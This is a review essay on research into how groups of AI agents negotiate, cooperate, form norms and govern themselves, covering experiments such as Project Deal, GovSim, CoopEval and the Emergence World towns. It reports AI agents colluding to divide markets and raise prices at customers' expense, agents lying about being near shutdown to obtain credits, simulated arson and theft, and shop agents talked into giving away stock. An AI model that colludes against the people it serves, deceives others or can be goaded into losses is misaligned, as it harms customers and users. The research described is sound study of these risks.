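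The competition's agents faced only each other, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse. Much of the newer work also lacks a comparison with people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for instance, covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models and compares the results with a theoretical optimum rather than with human buyers and sellers.

### Agents that trade for their users

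Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiation with real goods instead of invented ones. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents did all the negotiating without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees rated the deals as about fair to both sides.

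Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Its users also completed about two more deals each. Haiku's users might otherwise have made those deals, so they don't show that better agents made the group as a whole richer.

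People with the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, which is not far from an even split. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller disadvantage in retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more. It also gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

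In September, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books. After a five-minute chat with an employee, an agent ranked ten books by how much it thought the employee would like them. It agreed with the employee's own ranking on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they were trading for. This supports those who answered Dai that many coordination problems are about information rather than conflicting values.

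In both Anthropic experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions. In Project Deal, users who told their agents to bargain hard got no significantly different prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Instructions had large effects in the MIT competition, but entrants all used the same model and had days to test and refine what they wrote.

AI agents can also choose badly in larger markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where some agents shop for consumers and others sell for competing businesses, the shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast reply could be worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as a good one. The market would get worse as sellers learned to put speed ahead of quality.

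People can exploit agents too, if they have time to keep trying. Anthropic let an early version of its shopkeeping agent run a small shop in its office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked another shop agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A shop agent is more exposed than GPT-5 was when it faced one student at a time for six rounds of messages. A whole office tries to trick the shop agent for fun, and a single bad argument that works can lose it all its stock.

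### Helping people agree

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and reasoned discussion. It works on small groups who disagree about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age:

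1. Each member privately writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If a majority would prefer one draft to every other draft, that draft wins.
5. Members read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
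6. The first model drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the ranking and voting steps pick a winner again.

The ranking step accounts for much of the system's success. A language model asked for a compromise can easily write one that is bland or pleases only the majority. Here the model writes many candidates, and a simulated vote discards most of them. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than was proportional to the minority's size.

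More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In the comparison with human mediators, one participant in each group wrote a group statement from the same opinions and could earn a bonus if the others liked it. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and rated it clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups was about 8 percentage points higher after the discussion.

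A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The statements were also not binding, so nobody had to give anything up. However, the machine used models that are now several years old, and its method would work with any newer model. The agreement was between people, so the experiment is better evidence of how well AI could help human institutions than of how AIs would settle their own disputes.

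*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) comes closer to real bargaining. Pairs of people negotiated, some with the help of AI systems acting as information fiduciaries, which must handle information in the interest of the people who trust them. Among the 319 participants who reached an agreement and rated it, average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7 with the AI and 4.90 without it. Participants with the AI also thought their agreements were fairer, though no clearer or easier to carry out. Since both sides were more satisfied on average, the AI probably wasn't just helping one side take more.

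### Persuading people

Most persuasion experiments compare how far people change their minds after talking to an AI or to another person. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as a person. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later experiments found a clearer advantage for AI.

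Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was more persuasive than humans who were paid a bonus for success. People taking a quiz followed the model's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often, and it was better at steering them to both right and wrong answers. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect on political opinions by up to 51 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

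AI can probably already out-argue most people in a short written conversation. This ability is worrying for other reasons, but it does little to help AIs coordinate with each other. Other agents should not rely on an agent that persuades people with many half-true claims, and two such agents would have good reason to ignore each other. Persuasion matters more if AIs have to get people to accept their rules.

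### Do models get wiser by debating?

In one form of debate between AI models, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one, and AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. The debates therefore gave judges useful information, at least where debaters could support their claims with quotations from the story.

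In the other version, which is closer to a committee, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and try again until they agree. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that three copies of a model answered 82 percent of a set of arithmetic problems correctly after two rounds, compared with 67 percent for one copy working alone. Many developers took up the idea.

Later work suggests that most of the benefit comes from having several answers, not from the discussion. Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a simple majority vote over the agents' first answers produced most of the gain from debate. They also proved that, in a simplified model of debate, another round of discussion leaves the agents' average chance of being right unchanged. Some agents switch from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, but the discussion itself doesn't favour correct answers.

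Andrea Wynn and colleagues (2025) found that debate can also make models less accurate as it goes on, even when strong models outnumber weak ones. Models often dropped a correct answer after reading a peer's mistaken reasoning, and were more likely to agree than to object. Models that read one another's answers are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which makes a final vote less reliable. Human committees have the same problem, so a consensus that today's models reach through discussion deserves no more trust than one a committee reaches the same way.

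Models agree too easily about facts, where they have nothing at stake, but can be much worse at reaching agreement when several of them have different goals. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), groups of language models negotiated repeatedly. In one setting, they reached agreement 47 percent of the time without information about whom to trust and 53 percent at best with it, a gain smaller than the margin of error. In another, the information raised the rate from 36.5 to 46 percent. Pairs of models in *PieArena* usually closed their deal, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

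## Do groups of AI agents sustain cooperation and create norms?

Two agents can make a deal, but a convention has to spread through a group, and a norm has to last even when some members would gain by breaking it. Researchers have tested whether groups of language model agents can form conventions and sustain norms, often with games that people had played first.

### Agreeing on a name

Conventions should be easy for agents to form and keep, since nobody gains by breaking one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents that all ran the same model. A program repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Agents had a memory of only their own last five meetings and no information that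 they belonged to a group.

The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 converged about as quickly as groups of 24. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. Once one letter was slightly more common, agents using it matched more often, so more agents adopted it. People playing this kind of game also settle on shared names without central direction, and Ashery and colleagues did not set out to measure whether people or AI agents do it better.

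When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. Groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first meeting, which is no different from chance, but 56.3 percent of the time in their third.

This happened because the agents responded differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. With M and Q swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

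*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who found that larger groups are more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000 simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. This could help AIs coordinate, because separate groups would arrive at the same convention without meeting, but a bad convention could also appear in all of them at once.

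Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to convert everyone else. In the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups dropped their weaker convention even without any added agents. AI conventions can be much easier or much harder to overturn than human ones, and a group that one persistent member can convert is an easy target for an attacker.

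### Fishing from one lake

Shared resources are harder to manage because each agent gains by taking more. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around the kind of problem that Ostrom studied. In the fishing version, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
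2. The agents learn what everyone caught and can discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A group survives if its fishery lasts 12 months. The agents can safely catch 10 tons each, since the 50 tons they leave will double to 100.

Taking only slightly more uses up all the fish in three months. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and the agents take all 40 in the third month. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with the 120 it could have caught over the year.

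Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this version and on two others with the same mathematics, about grazing sheep and polluting a river. The best model, GPT-4o, survived in 53 percent of runs (8 of 15). Claude 3 Opus survived in 47 percent, most models never survived, and the smallest ones used up the resource in the first month. The study compared the models with the best possible result rather than with people, so we don't know how people would have done in this exact game.

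The instructions didn't encourage greed. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to the agents not working out what would happen to the stock if everyone acted as they did. Explaining this in the prompt improved survival significantly. Discussion also cut overuse by 21 percent, much as it raised earnings in Ostrom's experiments.

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the arithmetic they got wrong is trivial for current ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example from the same fishery in which agents first had to reason about their roles and about who else was using the resource. All five then took exactly 10 tons in the first month without any of them proposing it. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one good month how often such groups survive a year.

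Better foresight may not be enough, either. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), groups of agents overused a shared energy reserve. In the main setting, this was a mistake even by selfish standards, because purely selfish players would have kept the reserve going so they could use it later. Other researchers have changed GovSim, for example by adding elected leaders or, in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), rules that the agents can rewrite.

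Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group could keep cooperating after an outsider joined. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable catch. Then a newcomer joined whose only goal was its own profit and who hadn't seen the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In one of the better runs, the newcomer began with a huge catch and cut back after the others talked to it. This looks like a real norm, since members objected to a breach and the offender changed its behaviour, but talking was their only way to enforce it and often wasn't enough.

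### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents stronger means of enforcement. They used a public goods game that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with people in 2006, which provides a human baseline. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join a group with fines and rewards or one without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60 percent, as in Fehr and Gächter's game.

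A fine cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the target 1. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a personal reputation. The instructions explained the payoffs but didn't tell the agents to maximise them. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone gave everything and 40 if nobody gave anything. Both totals include a separate allowance of 20 tokens for fines and rewards.

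| Players | Tokens given, out of 20 | Tokens earned per round | Fines for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
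| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose names begin with "o", work through a problem at length before answering. As a group, they gave less than the ordinary models, the best of which gave as much as people did. About 69 percent of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, and its explanations included textbook arguments for free-riding.

This is good evidence that skill at reasoning doesn't automatically make agents cooperate, but weaker evidence that reasoning makes them less cooperative. The o3-mini agents gave more when they reasoned for longer, although the high-effort version and o1-preview each had only one run. The high-effort o3-mini agents still earned less than if they had all kept their tokens, because they fined each other so much.

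People mostly punished, while every model preferred rewards. This could be an advantage, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, whereas a fine destroys 4 tokens. GPT-4o never fined anyone and earned almost exactly what its contributions would have produced if no tokens had been destroyed. But rewards may work less well against a determined free-rider, and groups made up of copies of one cooperative model rarely include one.

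### Giving selfish agents a reason to cooperate

Newer models seem much less likely to cooperate unprompted than older ones. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, by then an old model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

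Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with 80 percent probability after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see how the new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows, for example to cooperate if everyone has delegated and otherwise to defect.
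- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts can make cooperating each player's best choice. In the agents' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The agents wrote the contracts and mediators' plans themselves and then voted on which to use.

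| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain achieved | After better-earning models replace worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, users abandon the few agents that still cooperate. Adding a mechanism makes cooperation nearly universal, as users instead abandon the agents that handle it badly. GPT-4o, the most generous model in the plain games, earned the least under mediation and contracts. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

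So smarter agents don't always cooperate more. These agents cooperated less when defecting benefited them and more when an institution made cooperation in their interest. This is roughly what we would expect from Dai's argument, which relies on mechanisms rather than goodwill. However, Tewolde and colleagues' software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan automatically, so the agents never had to find a way to make their commitments binding. Cooperation that comes from repeating the game is more impressive in this respect because it needs no outside enforcement.

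Even current models can miss an outcome that is best for everyone. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by abandoning the joint hunt, but each can safely hunt something smaller alone. GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

### Reputation and gossip

Reputation worked poorly in these tests, and it worked even less well when agents had more information about past partners. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people tended to give more when third parties rewarded helping than when the recipient returned the help directly.

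Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) got far better results in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They ran 20 agents, some selfish and some public-spirited, on the small model GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation in words, scored it, and decided whether to stay in contact. Agents could also gossip about each other.

| Share of cooperative choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investing with a partner |
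|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

One likely reason for the difference is that Ren and colleagues' agents could drop bad partners, whereas Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random. Ren and colleagues' cooperative agents formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. *Bias Cascade* (2026), which tests whether groups of AI agents reproduce the direction of known social effects, supports this explanation. Letting agents change partners had the expected effect in 85 percent of cases, and allowing punishment in a public goods game did in 90 percent. Making reputations public had the expected effect in only 40 percent of cases and the opposite effect in 55 percent.

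Agents that can choose their partners therefore have a fairly dependable way to sustain cooperation. This works less well when the agents can't leave, for example because several companies' agents have to share one power grid.

About 90 percent of the agents' gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy-saving game was positive, such as praise for neighbours' community spirit, unlike human gossip. This did no visible harm in the game, but a group that rarely passes on warnings could be slow to notice a cheat who behaves well towards most members.

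### Who punishes those who don't punish?

Fines raise a further problem, because punishing a free-rider benefits everyone but uses up only the punisher's resources. One solution is a metanorm, under which members also punish those who fail to punish free-riders. Axelrod studied metanorms with simple programs in the 1980s, and Ilya Horiguchi and colleagues did the same with language models in 2024.

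Anagnou and Salge report that the agents did evolve metanorms. But when the researchers prompted them to start out very bold and vengeful, 2 of 10 runs ended with nearly everyone cheating. Punishment can sustain bad norms as well as good ones. In those two runs, the agents punished anyone who punished a cheat, apparently because they saw the punishment as disrupting order.

Anagnou and Salge also describe a study of how norms of giving develop over generations. Groups of 12 copies of a model decided how much to give one another. After each game, the half that earned more survived, and new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among copies of GPT-4o, and often collapsed among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. When fines were available, Claude used them sparingly and did somewhat better, while Gemini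 overused them and lost resources. People overused fines in Ostrom's experiments too. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so starting conditions matter too.

Some AI norms benefit the agents but harm everyone else. In a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one seller undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the price they settled on differed from run to run. Customers paid more as a result, which is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's worry that AIs will cooperate with each other and leave people out.

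The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield uses the term normative competence for, roughly, the ability to work out what a community accepts and punishes, to act accordingly, and to take part in enforcement. An agent can have this ability without starting out with the right values. It could join a community whose rules its developers had never heard of and learn to follow them.

Existing experiments test parts of normative competence. GovSim's newcomer had to discover what the group it joined expected, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents could pay to enforce giving. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a fishery adapted from GovSim, with norms from a United Nations code of conduct for fishing, such as reporting catches honestly. The researchers supply those norms, so the experiment can test whether agents keep and enforce rules but not whether they can create good ones.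 The naming game hardly tests normative competence, because agents have no incentive to break the convention.

### Did the agents recognise the experiment?

Most of these games are famous, and models' training data includes descriptions of them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given each simulation's instructions, six recent models correctly identified what it was studying in 65.2 percent of cases overall and in about 91 percent of those on public goods and shared resources.

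The models also judged that 50.6 percent of the instructions steered agents towards a particular result, although they agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Only 14 simulations met all six of the review's principles for sound design.

The reviewers then reran five experiments with better designs. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original instructions had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the fake story fell from 56 to 33 percent. In another, agents had seemed to avoid being friends with two enemies at once, as one theory says people do. The share of cases that fit the theory fell from 61 to 34 percent when agents had to learn about relationships through conversation instead of from a list. A third result, about how social networks grow, largely held up. None of the reruns was a public goods game or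 a shared fishery.

The criticism is most damaging to studies that use AI agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less if the question is how AI agents themselves behave, because an agent that leaves enough fish in the lake is cooperating even if it learned to from Ostrom's work. But real work rarely looks like a textbook game, and agents that cooperate when they recognise the problem may not do so when it looks like an ordinary dispute over computing time.

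Recognising the game could also make agents look less cooperative than they are. Textbooks explain that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so a model that recognises the game may give the textbook answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly checked for such effects by changing the game's parameters and retelling it as a story, and found that Llama 3.3 still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for many more checks of this kind, including on details as small as the format of each agent's personality description.

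### What do the agents themselves care about?

Anagnou and Salge raise a different objection, which would apply even if no model recognised any experiment. They argue that a shared behaviour counts as a norm only if it passes three tests:

1. The members of a group come to behave alike.
2. The behaviour depends on how members react to each other, so that it disappears if they can no longer reward or punish one another. A norm that members have already absorbed may outlast this.
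3. Similar groups can settle on different behaviours.

Animals that all drink at the only water hole fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-frequency traders who race to react faster than their rivals fail the third, because the race always leads towards the greatest possible speed, even though their reactions to each other drive it. The naming game passes all three tests in small groups. In groups above Flint's threshold it fails the third, because the models' built-in preferences determine which name wins. The result is still a convention in the ordinary sense.

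The second test assumes that the agents have something at stake. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers created the stakes by telling agents to maximise their points or by letting only high scorers into the next generation. The results therefore follow largely from the payoffs, much as the older theory predicts. They show that models can sustain a norm when researchers give them an incentive, but not which norms models would form for reasons of their own.

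Experiments on people also use artificial payoffs, but we already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. We know much less about what models aim for there. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to get a good deal, while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has assigned points to either aim. If thousands of such agents deal with each other every day, their norms will depend on how they weigh the two aims, which no public goods game measures.

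There are early signs that models respond to social pressure even when nobody has told them to care about their colleagues' opinions. In one study that Anagnou and Salge discuss, models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no right answer, after hearing their peers argue for the other side. Five of six models gave in more often when social pressure was higher, for example when the ballot carried their name or the peers were colleagues they would work with again. They presumably picked this up in training.

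Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing the same groups with and without explicit payoffs, and replaying the logs of working agents after removing their means of influencing each other. They add that researchers should measure what agents do rather than what they say, because an agent that breaks a norm may apologise, promise to change, and carry on as before.

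## Can groups of AI agents set up a government that works?

People may follow a norm just because others disapprove when they break it, but a government also has to get its members to obey decisions they voted against. A group of AI agents could live well under rules somebody else wrote, or improve those rules when they stop working. It could also start with no rules or officials and create an authority that its members obey, which is much harder. Researchers have run many experiments on living under given rules and a few on changing them, but hardly any on creating an authority from scratch.

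### Good rules against a bigger model

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared two ways to help a group that keeps getting things wrong: using a more capable model and changing how members share and check information.

One puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 cards with clues, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. No agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. Under Han's rules, each of four agents copied its four cards into a standard form, and a program checked every copy against the real card. The valid entries went into one shared table, which another agent used to choose the answer.

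With these rules, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, solved every puzzle. A 70-billion-parameter model without them, making the same number of calls, scored 58 percentage points lower, or about 42 percent. The small model's success depended on how many of the clues reached the table:

| How the cards were dealt | Decisive clues that reached the table | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
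| 3 agents with 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 agents with 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 agents with 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

A better reasoner can't deduce anything from a clue that never reaches it.

In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, creating a false consensus. Checking each report against the original record fixed this, but voting and debate didn't, because the errors weren't independent. The small model with this checking rule scored 68 points higher than the large model without it.

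Checking helps only if the checker can recognise a false report. Han simulated a group in which some members could profit by lying. Inspecting 10 percent of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 percent. When inspections couldn't reveal lies, none of the four penalty levels Han tried made a difference. Han used simple programs as the liars because the Llama and Mistral models tested in that role reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Models that lie when they negotiate, as several did in *PieArena*, would be a harder test.

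More capable models may also need fewer rules. Han tested three models on related tasks, such as working out which records were still current and which expert to rely on. The rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat. They didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, apparently because it could do the same work directly from the raw information. These results are rough because each task had only ten trials, and none of the tasks was the card puzzle.

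If this pattern holds, groups of very capable AIs could do without some of the procedures that human organisations use to sort information. They would still need to combine scattered information and catch members who cheat. The experiments show that good institutions help groups of AI agents, but they don't show that agents can invent those institutions, because Han wrote all the rules.

### Written principles and enforced rules

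Rules are harder to keep when breaking them is profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a Cournot market, where companies choose how much to sell and the price falls as total sales rise. Two AI agents ran competing companies that sold several products. Earlier work had found that such agents learn to divide the market between them without being told to.

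To see why this pays, suppose two products cost nothing to make, and the price of each is $12 minus $1 for every unit of it on the market. If both companies sell both products, each sells 4 units of each at $4 and earns $32 in total. If each company takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at $6 and earns $36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit and get fewer goods. Either company could earn another $9 by selling 3 units of the other's product, so the arrangement lasts only if neither does.

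Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran three versions of the market 90 times each. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Giving the agents a written constitution that prohibited collusion did not reliably reduce it. In the third version, a public document listed the penalties for collusion and the ways to regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market's results, and another applied the penalties. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs, even though the companies could still sell whatever quantities they liked.

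So monitoring and penalties worked better than a statement of principles, as Ostrom's work on human communities would suggest. But the agents had coordinated very well at their customers' expense before anyone governed them. If the two companies had designed their own government, they would have had no reason to prohibit collusion, since the customers had no vote.

### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to the simulated fishery that Piatti and colleagues built. They also made the lake less predictable by multiplying the remaining stock after each round by a random number between 1 and 3, so in the worst case nothing grew back.

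Four candidates each proposed a plan for the round, and the one with the most votes became leader. Every agent then decided privately how much to catch, and the leader had no power to stop anyone from overfishing. The leader saw the true figures, wrote a report on them and opened the discussion. In some versions the leader could lie in the report, but rival candidates could later expose the lie.

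Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 percent and made the fishery last 128.6 percent longer. Voters most often chose candidates whose instructions told them to care about the group's catch. The result is encouraging because the agents followed a leader who could only persuade them. However, every agent in the leaderless groups had neutral instructions, so some of the improvement may come from adding members who were told to care about the group.

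It is also unclear what kind of leader works best. Faulkner and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of a colony on Mars in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping the group alive, perhaps because they put more pressure on others to contribute. In both cases, the researchers created the role of leader, and the agents only had to fill it or follow the leader.

### Five towns with a constitution

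Longer simulations give agents more opportunity to make their own rules. In Project Sid, an early example released in 2024, the startup Altera put about a thousand agents into the video game *Minecraft*. DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) recounts that the agents took up different jobs, traded in markets and developed something like a religion. But the simulation lasted only four hours, or 12 days of game time, and the agents relied on informal norms.

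The company Emergence AI set up a more formal system. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that each started with ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and they had to spend credits to recharge. They could earn credits by persuading the other agents to vote them a reward for their achievements.

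Every town began with the same five-article constitution, which required agents to vote and explained how to amend it. Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70 percent of all agents supported it. In a full town, that meant the proposer and six others. An administrator, an AI agent that worked for the simulation and did not live in the town, then put the law into effect.

The company's own announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives these crime figures:

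| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

Press reports mostly repeat these numbers correctly. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society without crime. But heise's *Research simulation* reports two laws in the GPT town and many in the Grok town, whereas Akkil and colleagues report that nobody in the GPT town ever voted and that the Grok town produced only a few proposals.

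The crime counts are less exact than they look. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed town's crimes by agent adds up to 237, not 352. They also give two different figures, 28 and 56, for the number of fires one agent started. The differences between the towns are too large for these discrepancies to change the overall comparison.

### Was the Claude town well governed?

In the Claude town, 98 percent of the 332 votes cast on 58 proposals were in favour. Many accounts of the experiment wrongly give this figure as the share of proposals approved. Emergence AI interprets the voting as rubber-stamping, and the agents' instructions had told them not to vote for everything.

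The voting rule may make the agents look more united than they were, though. A proposal became law automatically once six agents had joined the proposer in voting for it, and the average proposal received only 5.7 votes. A popular proposal may often have passed before agents who disliked it could vote against it.

The agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, reputation scores, and a requirement that public claims be testable. But getting a proposal accepted was one way for an agent to restore its "influence", a need the simulation tracked alongside energy, so the agents had a reason to pass laws whether or not the town needed them. Akkil and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agents obeyed the laws, which is the most important thing to know about a government.

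"Crime" here means punching, theft and arson. It doesn't include lying, and the Claude town had more confirmed lies than any other town. In 18 messages, agents begged for credits by claiming that they had none left and were about to shut down, when they still had some according to the records. These messages came from only a handful of episodes, because an agent often sent the same lie to several neighbours.

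Still, ten agents stayed alive for two weeks without attacking or robbing each other, and they kept their political system running. All the agents in the Gemini town also survived, but they never got crime under control, even though they had the same constitution and could have voted to expel offenders. The same rules produced very different societies depending on the model.

### Neighbours who burn down your house

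In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown. One of them, Flora, repeatedly set buildings on fire. On day 10, after Flora had burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade and attacked the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only crimes in more than 4,000 actions.

Emergence AI concludes that safe agents can learn bad norms from their neighbours. Kade's behaviour looks at least as much like revenge by an agent whose government had failed to protect it. Neighbours also improved agents' behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Testing one model on its own would not have predicted either result.

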